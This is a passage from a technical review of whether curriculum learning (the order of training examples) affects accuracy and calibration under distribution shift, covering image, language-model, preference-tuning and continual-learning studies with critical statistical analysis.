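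Such a test would have to keep the optimizer the same. When Morosini and colleagues trained a larger network for 10,000 steps, SGD gave a test ECE of 0.081 and an accuracy of 75.2%, while SAM gave 0.020 and 85.0%. With Muon, test ECE fell from 0.065 to 0.019 when they changed only the loss, to one that rewards large margins even when the input changes slightly. A curriculum would need a large effect to match either change.

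### A curriculum combined with label smoothing

Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023), in *Confidence-Aware Calibration and Scoring Functions for Curriculum Learning*, report that their curriculum improves both accuracy and calibration. However, they combine it with a form of label smoothing, which produces most of the improvement in calibration.

The image experiments use CIFAR10-H, in which about 50 people labelled each of 10,000 photographs. An image counts as easy if the annotators agree on it or if an ordinary network gives its true label a high probability. The curriculum ignores the loss on hard images early in training, then gradually includes them. The annotators' or the network's confidence also determines how much probability the smoothing moves away from each label.

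For ResNet-34, one of the paper's two image networks, ECE was 0.120 with ordinary training, 0.047 with the best combination of smoothing and curriculum, and 0.050 with the same smoothing but no curriculum. Smoothing therefore accounts for 0.070 of the 0.073 reduction, or about 96%, and the curriculum for the remaining 0.003. The table compares all the image results with and without a curriculum, keeping the smoothing the same within each comparison.

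| Smoothing based on | Ranking based on | ResNet-34, no curriculum | ResNet-34, curriculum | DenseNet-121, no curriculum | DenseNet-121, curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Network | 0.0557 | 0.0560 | 0.0437 | 0.0413 |
| Network | People | 0.0557 | 0.0543 | 0.0437 | 0.0556 |
| People | Network | 0.0503 | 0.0623 | 0.0397 | 0.0521 |
| People | People | 0.0503 | 0.0473 | 0.0397 | 0.0360 |

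The curriculum lowered ECE in four of the eight comparisons and raised it in the other four. The reductions were at most 0.004, while three of the increases were about 0.012. This fits the finding of Obadinma and colleagues that curricula usually have a negligible effect on calibration. Accuracy rose by 0.6 to 1.2 points in all eight comparisons, so it can improve even when calibration does not.

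Ao and colleagues give one figure for each combination and don't report how much results vary between seeds, so differences of a few thousandths could be due to chance. In every experiment, they also tuned the share of the data the curriculum starts with and the point at which it ends. The settings that gave the best accuracy started with more of the data and ended the curriculum earlier, which brings the schedule closer to ordinary training.

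Two text networks classified artwork titles by emotion. The curriculum lowered their ECE in seven of eight comparisons, by 0.010 to 0.030, and raised it by 0.057 in the eighth. The test set had only about 820 titles, so these figures are noisier than the image results. Ao and colleagues never combined a curriculum with the usual loss, and their test data came from the same sources as their training data.

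### Separating order from exposure

An easy-first schedule can change both when a network sees hard examples and how many it sees. Shin and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Curriculum Learning as Transport*, separated the two using 12 synthetic tasks, such as reversing a sequence or completing a string of brackets. They made each task harder in one or more controlled ways, such as lengthening the sequence, which gave 33 ladders of difficulty. They trained on each ladder with small, medium and large budgets, for 99 conditions in total.

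The schedules set the share of each batch drawn from each difficulty level. Suppose there are five levels and training moves from level 1 to level 5. Halfway through, a linear schedule draws half of each batch from level 1 and half from level 5. A transport schedule draws from level 3 instead, because it moves through the intermediate levels. The table compares the transport schedule with ordinary training, which draws equally from every level throughout.

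| Budget | All levels, ordinary | All levels, transport | Hardest level, ordinary | Hardest level, transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 56.6% | 56.6% | 39.9% | 46.3% |
| Medium | 79.2% | 79.7% | 66.1% | 72.1% |
| Large | 92.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% | 89.7% |

The curriculum hardly changed average accuracy over all levels, but it raised accuracy on the hardest level by 4 to 6 points. Under a subpopulation shift that left only the hardest problems, its advantage at the medium budget would be 6.0 points instead of 0.5. Ordinary training would be the better choice if most problems were easy, because it was more accurate on the easiest level.

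To test whether order was responsible, Shin and Alvarez-Melis trained another model on the same total share of each level, but mixed in fixed proportions throughout. It did not match the easy-first model on hard problems. They also reversed the schedule, keeping the totals the same. The easy-first version was more accurate than the reversed one on the hardest level in 92 of the 99 conditions. Order therefore affects accuracy on these tasks even when total exposure does not change.

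Part of the gain may come from finishing on hard problems, since the reversed schedule shifted accuracy towards easy ones. But easy problems also prepare a network for hard ones. In a separate experiment, networks trained on one level and then moved to a harder one. Suppose a network that starts on the hardest level needs half of that level's training stage to reach some accuracy. According to the fitted results, a network that had first completed a full stage on an easier level would need only about 6% of the hardest level's stage. Its total training time would still be about twice as long, because it includes the easier stage.

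Pacing mattered here as well. Shin and Alvarez-Melis varied it with a parameter $\gamma$, which places training at position $(k/T)^\gamma$ along the path from easy to hard after $k$ of $T$ steps. With $\gamma = 10$, training stays in the first eighth of the path for the first 81% of steps. With $\gamma = 0.1$, it reaches the last eighth after 26% of steps. Accuracy collapsed at both extremes when each end of the path was also concentrated on a single level, because the network then trained on little more than one level. Moderate pacing with more varied mixtures worked well over a broad range. Obadinma and colleagues reported a similar danger for calibration, but Shin and Alvarez-Melis measured only accuracy.

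Pre-training made the order matter much less. After brief pre-training on a mixture of nine of the tasks, the easy-first schedule led the reversed one by 13.5 points and the fixed mixture with the same totals by 3.9. After the longest pre-training, those leads shrank to 2.3 and 0.2 points. The curriculum also lost its advantage when the researchers fine-tuned pre-trained language models on ordinary exam questions. Roschewitz and colleagues found that pre-trained image models were the best calibrated under shift, so a curriculum may have the least effect on the models developers would most want to use.

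A vision experiment in *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* (2025) also held the examples fixed and changed only their order. It used CIFAR-10 images with a distractor added. In the 25,000 easy examples, the distractor was a plain black image. The best schedule used easy images for the first 35% of the training set, then all the hard ones, then the remaining easy ones. Easy-first and hard-first schedules gave the highest test error, averaged over 30 seeds. Comparing only those two orders would have missed the effect of order, so the similarity Obadinma and colleagues found between curricula and anti-curricula does not prove that order is irrelevant to calibration.

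### Curricula on shifted images

The model that Saglietti and colleagues analyse shows how a curriculum could affect accuracy under shift. Let $\Delta$ be the variance of the noise in the irrelevant inputs. The network's accuracy is

$$A = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\left(\frac{R}{\sqrt{T\,(Q_r + \Delta\, Q_i)}}\right)$$

where $Q_r$ and $Q_i$ measure the size of the network's weights on relevant and irrelevant inputs, $T$ measures the size of the correct weights, and $R$ measures how well the network's weights line up with them. A test set with a larger $\Delta$ than the training data is a case of covariate shift.

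A network that has learned the relevant weights perfectly but puts a fifth of its total squared weight on irrelevant inputs has an accuracy of 85% at $\Delta = 1$ and 75% at $\Delta = 4$. If a better schedule halved $Q_i$, accuracy would rise to 89% and 80%, a slightly larger gain on the noisier data. Doubling all the weights would not change the accuracy the formula gives, but it would make a network that turns its output into a probability more confident. A curriculum could therefore improve accuracy under shift and still make calibration worse.

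Studies of curricula on corrupted images have mostly measured accuracy. *FastDINOv2* (2025) uses a curriculum that starts pre-training on low-resolution images and moves to higher resolution. The curriculum made the model more robust to corruptions such as fog and brightness changes, which alter the broad pattern of an image more than its fine detail. Because it changes the images themselves, the result is not evidence about the effect of reordering a fixed set of examples.

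*Flatness-aware Curriculum Learning via Adversarial Difficulty* (2025) reports accuracy on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for several curricula, each with SGD and with SAM. SAM gave higher accuracy than SGD with every curriculum. The paper's own curriculum with SAM reached 76.0% on corrupted CIFAR-10 and 51.0% on corrupted CIFAR-100. SAM also had the lowest test ECE under the usual loss in experiments by Morosini and colleagues, although they used ordinary test images. An improvement that appears only when a curriculum is combined with SAM should not be credited to the curriculum until SAM alone has been tested in the same way.

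*Supervision-Adaptive Curriculum and Guarded Anti-Curriculum Learning for Dense Prediction* (2026) comes closer to a direct test because it measures both robustness to corruption and calibration. Its models mark which pixels of a photograph belong to a camouflaged animal or object. The paper reports robustness as the share of a model's clean score that remains after corruption, which can mislead when clean scores differ. A model that falls from 0.80 to 0.60 keeps 75% of its score, while one that falls from 0.90 to 0.65 keeps only 72% but scores higher on both clean and corrupted images.

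The paper compares its training method, PaceShift, with temperature scaling on calibration. Temperature scaling gave a slightly lower ECE but needed a separate labelled dataset, which PaceShift did not. PaceShift was also less confident on the pixels it got wrong. A curriculum would have a clearer advantage if it kept a model calibrated where a fixed temperature fails. Showing this requires measuring ECE at each strength of corruption, as Ovadia and colleagues did.

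## Curricula in language-model training

Reordering training images rarely changed an image classifier's accuracy or calibration, except when training was very short or many labels were wrong. Order is more likely to matter for language models, because each example is used only a few times and one that comes at an unhelpful point in training is seldom repeated. Developers usually pre-train a model in a single pass over a huge collection of text, then fine-tune it in a few passes over a much smaller dataset.

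### Reordering 20,000 maths problems

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, fine-tuned three models on the same 20,000 maths problems with worked solutions and changed only the order of the problems. The models were Gemma3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama3.1-8B, none of which had been instruction-tuned. Every run made three passes over the data and used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

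The researchers ranked the problems by ten measures of difficulty and used each ranking in both directions, giving 20 orders per model. A larger language model estimated the number of reasoning steps, the complexity of the symbols and the difficulty of the wording. Two other measures came from the trained model's repeated attempts at each problem: the share that were correct, and the variance in correctness, which is highest when half the attempts succeed. The remaining five came from the probabilities the model gave to its own words.

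Each model was then tested on five sets of 512 problems. One set contained new problems from MetaMathQA, the source of the training data, and the other four came from other collections. The table shows accuracy for the ranking by reasoning steps.

| Model and order | MetaMathQA (ID) | ASDiv | GSM8K | MathBench | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, random | 59.6% | 74.0% | 62.5% | 38.1% | 18.6% |
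| Llama-8B, fewest steps first | 54.5% | 77.3% | 60.4% | 35.7% | 21.9% |
| Llama-8B, most steps first | 63.7% | 77.7% | 70.9% | 38.7% | 20.3% |
| Mistral-7B, random | 54.3% | 68.6% | 60.4% | 36.7% | 18.8% |
| Mistral-7B, fewest steps first | 50.6% | 74.2% | 59.8% | 36.9% | 16.4% |
| Mistral-7B, most steps first | 60.2% | 73.2% | 65.6% | 38.1% | 17.6% |
| Gemma-4B, random | 51.2% | 73.4% | 53.5% | 35.4% | 21.7% |
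| Gemma-4B, fewest steps first | 54.5% | 75.8% | 54.3% | 35.8% | 25.8% |
| Gemma-4B, most steps first | 53.9% | 75.4% | 56.1% | 30.3% | 19.5% |

The shift is mild. Even with random order, all three models did better on ASDiv and GSM8K than on the in-distribution (ID) test. MetaMathQA also consists largely of rewritten training problems from GSM8K and MATH, so those two tests closely resemble the training data. The scores show how order affects different kinds of maths problem, but they are weak evidence about its effect in new domains.

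### Which differences exceed chance

With $n$ test problems, an accuracy of $p$ has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

An accuracy of 60% on 512 problems has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. If two such scores are independent, their difference has a standard error of about 3 points.

Llama's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 62.5% to 70.9%, a difference of 43 correct answers, or 2.9 standard errors. Mistral's accuracy on MATH fell from 18.8% to 16.4%, a difference of 12 correct answers, or only one standard error, so the drop could easily be chance.

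Even the Llama gain is less impressive because it is one of 300 comparisons with random order (20 orders, three models and five tests). Sixteen of the differences exceed two standard errors, compared with about 13 expected by chance, excluding a row of Mistral results that seems to duplicate another by mistake. Comparing answers problem by problem might be more sensitive, since the models presumably answered the same 512 problems, but the published averages don't allow this.

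All 20 orders for a model also share one random-order run as their baseline. None of Mistral's orders beat that run on MATH, while nearly all of them beat it on ASDiv, whichever end of the ranking came first. Sorting of any kind may hurt on MATH and help on ASDiv, but it is at least as likely that the baseline run scored high on MATH and low on ASDiv by chance. A few more random-order runs would show which explanation is right.

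Comparing the two directions of a ranking does not require the baseline. Jia and colleagues also trained on coarser versions of their orders, splitting the problems into three tiers and shuffling within each tier. The table shows the GSM8K accuracy of most-steps-first training minus that of fewest-steps-first training.

| Difference on GSM8K, in points | Llama-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
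| Full ranking | +10.5 | +5.9 | +1.8 |
| Three tiers | +5.7 | +3.1 | −2.5 |

This is the best-supported effect in the study, at least for the two larger models. It may come from ending training on short problems, which could suit a test of school word problems. It may also come from the learning rate, which fell along a cosine curve after a brief warm-up, so the early problems had more influence on the weights.

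Other large effects disappeared when problems were sorted into three tiers instead of ranked exactly. With the exact ranking, Llama scored 70.1% on GSM8K when it started with the problems on which its word choices were most certain, and 56.8% in the reverse order. That 13-point difference is far too large to be explained by the choice of test problems. With three tiers, the scores were 63.5% and 62.5%. Either the exact ranking matters a great deal or results vary widely between training runs. If they vary widely, a standard error based only on the test problems is too small.

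These results offer little support for a general rule about when to put easy problems first. Jia and colleagues conclude that whether easy-to-hard or hard-to-easy order works better depends on the model, the task and the measure of difficulty, but results that varied by chance would show much the same pattern.

They also kept the order random and gave some words more weight in the loss, based on the model's current uncertainty. They tried six versions of this weighting with two models on three tests, and all 36 scores were at least 4 points below those of the ordinary random-order runs.

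### Confidence without correctness

Jia and colleagues also report that easy-first training makes a model more cautious and hard-first training makes it more decisive. To measure this, they trained Llama on several orders and recorded its uncertainty on 200 problems from each test. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Two of the measures for an answer of $T$ tokens are

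$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t)\right), \qquad \text{logit gap} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\log p_t^{(1)} - \log p_t^{(2)}\right)$$

where $p(y_t)$ is the probability of the token the model wrote, and $p_t^{(1)}$ and $p_t^{(2)}$ are the probabilities of the two likeliest tokens at that point. A confident model has a low perplexity and a large gap.

The results don't fit the conclusion well. Training from low to high perplexity gave a lower final perplexity than the reverse order, so starting with easy problems made the model more confident. Training from small to large gaps, which the researchers label "forward", gave a smaller final gap. A small gap means the model is unsure, so this order started with the hard problems and left the model less confident. On both measures, an easy start went with higher confidence. The researchers report the opposite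 pattern for the total entropy of an answer, but that total also grows with the answer's length.

Whichever direction is right, these are changes in confidence and not yet changes in calibration, because none of the measures uses the correct answer. Suppose a model trained in random order is 60% accurate with an average confidence of 72%. Three curricula each lower its confidence to 66%, with different effects on accuracy:

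| | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 60% | 72% | +12 points |
| Curriculum A | 60% | 66% | +6 points |
| Curriculum B | 50% | 66% | +16 points |
| Curriculum C | 70% | 66% | −4 points |

All three models are more cautious than the original. A is less overconfident, B is more overconfident and C is slightly underconfident. The last column also sets a minimum for expected calibration error (ECE), since the gaps within bins can't average out to less than the overall gap:

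$$\text{ECE} \ge \left|\text{average confidence} - \text{accuracy}\right|$$

The uncertainty of individual tokens doesn't measure a model's confidence in its answer. A model may give "so" and "therefore" similar probabilities while giving a high probability to 12 as the final answer. A better measure of confidence would be the share of 20 sampled solutions to each test problem that reach the most common final answer. Comparing that share with whether the answer is right would give an ECE for each test. Jia and colleagues already sampled 20 solutions to each training problem to measure its difficulty, so the extra work would be modest.

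### Staged preference training for safety

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, report a larger effect on shifted data. They trained three models, each with 8 or 9 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests. Other developers had already removed the models' built-in refusals. Each training example paired a request with a safe response and an unsafe one.

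The training method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the safe response relative to the unsafe one. It measures progress against a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the starting model:

$$L = -\log\sigma(\beta\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}$$

Here $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ give the probabilities under the trained and reference models, $y^+$ is the safe response, $y^-$ is the unsafe one, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The constant $\beta$, set to 0.1, controls how far the model can move from the reference before the loss flattens out.

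To rank the pairs, the researchers let the untrained model answer each request and measured whether its answer was closer in meaning to the safe response or the unsafe one. Pairs for which it was closer to the safe response counted as easy. Their full method, Staged-Competence, combines three changes:

1. It divides the ranked pairs into three stages, from easy to hard.
2. Within each stage, it draws from a pool that starts with the easiest pairs and gradually grows.
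3. After each stage, it replaces the reference model with the current model.

The researchers tested the models on three collections of harmful requests that were not in the training data. The table shows the share of harmful responses, averaged over the three collections and three seeds.

| Harmful responses | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Yi-1.5-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO, random order | 22.2% | 38.1% | 10.3% | 23.5% |
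| Easy-to-hard order only | 16.5% | 34.5% | 7.0% | 19.3% |
| Growing pool only | 18.3% | 18.8% | 4.6% | 13.9% |
| Stages with a new reference, shuffled within each | 18.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 19.1% |
| Staged-Competence | 13.9% | 13.3% | 2.6% | 9.9% |

The second row, which best isolates the effect of order, accounts for 4.2 of the 13.6 points by which the full method improved on standard DPO. The improvement was clear on Llama, where harmful responses on one collection, AdvBench, fell from 15.6% to 8.5% and the seeds differed by only about a point. On Qwen, order alone reduced harmful responses on AdvBench from 45.9% to 41.2%, but that drop is smaller than the standard deviation across seeds under random order, which was 10.3 points.

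The growing pool changes how often the model sees each pair as well as when. After a fraction $s$ of training, the pool contains roughly the easiest $\sqrt{s}$ of the pairs. In a run as long as $E$ ordinary passes, a pair at rank $d$, with 0 the easiest and 1 the hardest, therefore comes up about

$$E\int_{d^2}^{1}\frac{ds}{\sqrt{s}} = 2E(1-d)$$

times. With $E = 5$, the model sees the easiest pair ten times, a middling pair five times, and a pair harder than 90% of the others only once. The largest single improvement in the table could therefore come from extra practice on easy pairs, or from nearly leaving out the hardest ones. A run with the same totals in random order would test this. So would a hard-first run, but none of the five methods starts with the hard pairs.

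Replacing the reference model also strengthens the DPO updates that follow. Each update is scaled by $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$. If training has raised $\Delta$ to 30, this factor is 0.05. A new reference resets $\Delta$ to 0 and the factor to 0.5, which makes the scaling about ten times larger. Kumar and colleagues saw the margin between safe and unsafe responses jump at the start of each stage and attribute this to the harder data, but the reset alone could produce such jumps.

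### A shift in the mix of requests

A simple classifier could distinguish the test requests from the training requests almost perfectly. Types of harm that each made up less than 5% of the training data, such as malware, together accounted for 14% of the training requests but 39% of the test requests, which is close to a subpopulation shift.

On these rarer types, Staged-Competence cut harmful responses from 29.7% to 7.5%, and on the common types from 16.5% to 4.4%. Both are reductions of about three quarters, which looks more like a general improvement in refusing than a gain specific to distribution shift, although Kumar and colleagues emphasize that the drop in percentage points is larger for the rare types. The models still answered nearly all of the harmless requests in a test of over-refusal. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 1 to 3 points.

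On ID pairs, the trained models preferred the safe response slightly more often than with standard DPO, by 1 to 3 points, but the margin between the two responses was about 2.5 times as large. The researchers describe the larger margin as far greater confidence, but it could easily mean worse calibration. If $\beta\Delta$ is 2, DPO's formula implies an 88% probability that the safe response is preferred, and 2.5 times that margin implies 99.3%. A model that chose correctly 89% of the time would be well calibrated at the smaller margin and badly overconfident at the larger one. The reported margins leave out the reference model, so they can't be converted into probabilities this way, and the main results include no measure of calibration.

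### Shortcuts and shifted language tasks

In an earlier study, *Training Dynamics for Curriculum Learning*, Christopoulou, Lampouras and Iacobacci (2022) measured accuracy on both ID and shifted data for five language tasks. They first fine-tuned a RoBERTa "teacher" model and recorded its predictions on every training example after each pass. They counted an example as easy if the teacher gave it the right label early and often. They then trained a second copy of the model on an easy-first schedule, followed by ordinary random training. The table compares random order with the range of results from five curricula, averaged over three seeds.

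| Training data and shifted test | ID, random | ID, curricula | OOD, random | OOD, curricula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS, tested on Twitter paraphrases | 93.8% | 93.7–94.0% | 72.2% | 72.0–81.3% |
| SIQA, tested on CSQA | 68.4% | 67.3–69.2% | 44.6% | 43.9–45.8% |
| MNLI, tested on NLI Diagnostics | 87.3% | 87.4–87.7% | 61.5% | 61.1–62.1% |
| RTE, tested on HANS | 75.6% | 74.0–76.2% | 60.0% | 55.1–60.7% |
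| QNLI, tested on Adversarial SQuAD | 92.6% | 92.5–92.8% | 81.1% | 80.6–82.1% |

The curricula barely changed in-distribution accuracy. The one large gain under shift was on Twitter, where models trained on carefully edited sentence pairs had to recognize paraphrases in tweets. With random order, results on Twitter also varied widely across seeds, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points, compared with 0.3 on in-distribution data. The best of the five curricula reduced the Twitter deviation to 2.1 points. That curriculum also sampled more often from examples on which the teacher's prediction kept changing, so the gain doesn't come from order alone.

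On Twitter, ranking the training sentences by how predictable they were to the model before fine-tuning gave 83.0%, better than any of the five curricula. That ranking had almost no correlation with the teacher's difficulty ranking, so difficulty as measured by the teacher may not be what matters there.

Results on HANS bear on the concern that starting with easy examples strengthens shortcuts. Models do badly on its sentence pairs if they judge whether one sentence implies another by counting shared words. For example, "The judge near the lawyer laughed" contains all the words of "The lawyer laughed" but does not imply it. Four of the five curricula did worse than random order on HANS, two of them by almost 5 points, while their accuracy on in-distribution data changed by less than 2 points. We would expect this if the shortcut gave the right answer on the easy examples. The evidence is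 weak, though, because RTE has only 2,365 training examples and the fifth curriculum did slightly better than random order.

Christopoulou and colleagues measured only accuracy, so their results don't show whether the curricula that lowered accuracy on HANS also made the models more confident in their wrong predictions.

### When hard examples preserve easy skills

Ding and Ye (2026), in *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*, suggest why no order of training examples is best in every setting. They fine-tuned a small language model on three tasks, giving each schedule the same amount of training. A mixed schedule followed the easy-to-hard order but replaced half the examples at each stage with random ones.

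| Accuracy | Easy to hard | Mixed | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 20.5% | 19.0% | 16.4% |
| iGSM, synthetic maths problems | 35.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% |
| KodCode, programming problems | 58.0% | 58.2% | 60.7% |

An easy-to-hard schedule ends on hard examples alone, so it depends on those examples to preserve the skills the model learned earlier. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss on difficulty level $i$, the direction in which that loss rises fastest. A small training step on level $j$ changes the loss on level $i$ by about $-\eta\, g_i^\top g_j$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Dividing by the effect of training on level $i$ itself gives what Ding and Ye call relative transfer:

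$$\text{Re}(i,j) = \frac{g_i^\top g_j}{g_i^\top g_i}$$

A value of 1 means that a step on level $j$ helps level $i$ as much as a step on level $i$ would. A value of 0.2 means it helps a fifth as much, and a negative value means it makes performance on level $i$ worse. In Sudoku, transfer from the hardest puzzles to the easier ones was strong, so finishing training on hard puzzles did not hurt performance on the easier ones. Transfer was much weaker on the other two tasks, where examples from earlier levels were still useful at the end of training.

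Adjusting the mixture during training according to these values raised accuracy to 23.1%, 42.8% and 61.9%. This also changes how many examples come from each level, so the gain isn't due to the order of examples alone.

The same reasoning applies to shifted data if $i$ stands for the new domain instead of a difficulty level. Training on the data at the end of the schedule would help the new domain only if the gradients from the two pointed in similar directions. Checking this would require labelled examples from the new domain. The formula also concerns loss, which could fall through better accuracy or better calibration.

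### Order during pre-training

In pre-training experiments, it is again hard to tell whether a curriculum helps because of its ordering or because it leaves out bad data. *Beyond Random Sampling* (Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 0.5 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens of web text, ranked by properties such as length and variety of vocabulary. In the more successful settings, models reached the best score of random-order training in 18% to 45% fewer steps. Some then got worse near the end of training, when they reached the hardest and often messiest text.

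To separate the effect of selection from that of order, the researchers took three such runs and, for each, trained a new model on a shuffled copy of the text seen before the best checkpoint. The new models did better than models trained on randomly chosen text, so part of the gain came from selection. They did worse than the curriculum models, which saw the same text in curriculum order, so order seems to have helped too.

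One reason for caution is that the researchers chose the stopping point by the curriculum model's own best test score, which favours the ordered run. Their measure, average accuracy on eight benchmarks, is also not very sensitive for models this small. In a check of their hardware, an otherwise ordinary model of the same size scored 49% on a benchmark with two options per question, where guessing would average 50%, and 19% and 18% on two benchmarks with four options, where guessing would average 25%.

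A curriculum also worked as a warm-up. Models that trained on ordered text first and shuffled text afterward kept an advantage of up to 3.5% over models trained only on shuffled text. The advantage was about 3.1% after 100 billion tokens.

An average over benchmarks can hide opposite effects on different skills. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained models of 14 million to 1 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, using the same text for each ordering they compared. They tested grammar with pairs of sentences, one correct and one not, and counted how often the model gave the correct one a higher probability.

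Training first on text with few different verbs improved accuracy on one type of question by about 9 points on average, and on causative verbs by 4 to 5. Ordering text by word frequency, with rare words first, lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at least three" by about 14 points. The benefit for questions was largest in the smallest models and was gone at 410 million parameters. A curriculum could therefore seem harmless on a general test but still weaken a skill that matters more after a particular shift.

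Linguistic difficulty may not explain these results. Sorting by word frequency put much of the computer code first and much of the web text last, so the mix of sources changed during training along with the vocabulary. Elgaar and Amiri therefore describe their results as effects of ordering a mixed collection, not of difficulty itself. Reversing the verb ranking removed most of its accuracy advantage, but it also reversed the order of the sources.

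### Calibration as training proceeds

Pre-training studies rarely track calibration, but Durai (2025) did so in *Phases of Uncertainty*. Durai trained GPT-2 models on Wikipedia articles for 3,000 steps with five seeds, and measured how well their confidence in the next token matched their accuracy on both familiar text and news articles, which served as the shifted data.

| Steps | Entropy of predictions | ECE, Wikipedia | ECE, news |
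|---|---|---|---|
| 50–1,500 | 1.354 | 0.005 | 0.033 |
| 1,550–2,900 | 1.302 | 0.006 | 0.040 |
| 2,950–3,000 | 1.296 | 0.006 | 0.040 |

The fall in entropy means the models became slightly more confident between the first two phases. Their calibration, which compares confidence with correctness, got worse on both kinds of text. The maths study did not make this comparison. Further training raised ECE by 0.007, a small change compared with the increase of about 0.03 from moving from Wikipedia to news. Durai calls the last phase a plateau, but it covers only the final 50 steps, too few to show whether calibration would later recover.

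Durai did not compare different orders, and the curriculum studies measured accuracy or harmful responses on shifted data, but not ECE. No study therefore appears to have tested whether reordering training data changes a language model's calibration under shift.

As with image models, a curriculum that speeds up learning may leave a model having learned more after the same number of steps, so an experimenter could mistake an effect of training time for an effect of data order. Recording ECE and accuracy at regular checkpoints would let the experimenter compare two orders both after equal training and at equal accuracy.

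## Wild-Time: replay and other continual-learning methods on future data

Curricula reorder examples, while replay reuses old ones after newer data arrive. Researchers usually judge replay by how well it preserves accuracy on old data, but *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) tested a related method on data from later years.

### The benchmark

Wild-Time has five datasets and six tasks, since the hospital records in MIMIC-IV supply two of them.

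| Task | Input | Prediction | Training years | Test years | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | School portrait | Male or female | 1930–1970 | 1971–2013 | 14,901 |
| FMoW-Time | Satellite image | 62 types of land use | 2002–2012 | 2013–2017 | 76,863 |
| Readmission | Diagnosis and treatment codes | Return to hospital within 15 days | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 116,565 |
| Mortality | Diagnosis and treatment codes | Death in hospital | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 116,565 |
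| HuffPost | News headline | 11 news categories | 2012–2015 | 2016–2018 | 35,558 |
| arXiv | Title of a research paper | 172 subject categories | 2007–2016 | 2017–2022 | 1,017,448 |

FMoW-Time uses the satellite images from WILDS. Yao and colleagues describe its split in several inconsistent ways, so the table lists the years that match their image counts.

The main protocol uses this fixed split and measures average and worst-period performance across the test periods. A streaming protocol updates the model after each period and tests it on the next several, such as the next ten years of portraits. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) describes a similar protocol in CLEAR, an earlier benchmark of internet photographs from 2004 to 2014, where the model predicts labels for each new batch before training on it.

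### How much performance falls

Yao and colleagues report an average drop of 20% from past to future data, but in their results for standard training (ERM), the drops on the six tasks average 11.5 points, or about 15% of the original scores. In the worst test period for each task, the average drop is 17.7 points, or 22%.

Even these figures are higher than an arbitrary cut-off date would usually give, because Wild-Time tried training shares from 40% to 80% and kept each split with the largest drop for ERM. Choosing the split by ERM's results also puts ERM at a slight disadvantage against the other methods.

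Scores may drop on later years simply because the later data is harder. Wild-Time checked for this by training ERM on a mixture of all years and testing it on the later ones. Mixed training raised the mortality prediction score from 72.9 to 91.0 and improved four other tasks by about 4 to 13 points. Readmission fell from 61.3% to 57.2%, so there is no sign that the shift caused its original drop on later years. The mixed scores may be inflated, because the test set contains every example from the later years and some of them may also have been in the mixed training data.

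Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, correct for difficulty by dividing a model's accuracy on a later year by the accuracy of a model trained on that year:

$$g(t,\tau) = \frac{A(t,\tau)}{A(\tau,\tau)}$$

Here $A(t,\tau)$ is the accuracy on year $\tau$ of a model trained at time $t$. If an old model gets 45% right on a given year's data and a newly trained one gets 50%, $g$ is 0.9, however hard that year is. On FMoW-Time, a sequentially trained model kept $g$ above 0.6 for an average of 5.1 years, and the longest observable period was six years. The threshold is lenient, since it would let accuracy fall from 50% to 30%.

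### Four ways to train on one period after another

Sequential fine-tuning trains on each period in turn, starting from the weights that the previous period left behind. It does nothing to prevent forgetting.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and synaptic intelligence (SI) add a penalty for changing weights that mattered earlier:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \lambda \sum_i \Omega_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

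where $\theta_i^{\text{old}}$ is a weight's value after the previous period and $\Omega_i$ is its importance. EWC estimates importance from how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight. SI builds up its estimate during training, from how much each weight's movement lowered the loss.

Averaged gradient episodic memory (A-GEM) stores old examples. At each step it computes the gradient $g$ on new data and the gradient $g_{\text{ref}}$ on a random batch from memory. If $g^\top g_{\text{ref}}$ is negative, the step would raise the loss on the stored examples, so A-GEM replaces $g$ with

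$$\tilde{g} = g - \frac{g^\top g_{\text{ref}}}{g_{\text{ref}}^\top g_{\text{ref}}}\, g_{\text{ref}}$$

Otherwise it uses $g$ unchanged. *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* (2018) introduced the method as a version of GEM that needs less computation. GEM imposes a separate constraint for every earlier task.

Suppose a model has two weights, and the gradient is $g = (4, -2)$ on new examples and $g_{\text{ref}} = (1, 3)$ on stored ones. Their dot product is negative (−2), so A-GEM changes $g$ to $(4.2, -1.4)$. The dot product of the changed gradient with $g_{\text{ref}}$ is zero, so a small step leaves the loss on stored examples unchanged. Ordinary replay, as *LibContinual* (2025) describes, adds the loss on stored examples to the loss on new ones. If both losses count equally, the average gradient is $(2.5, 0.5)$, and a small step lowers the loss on stored examples.

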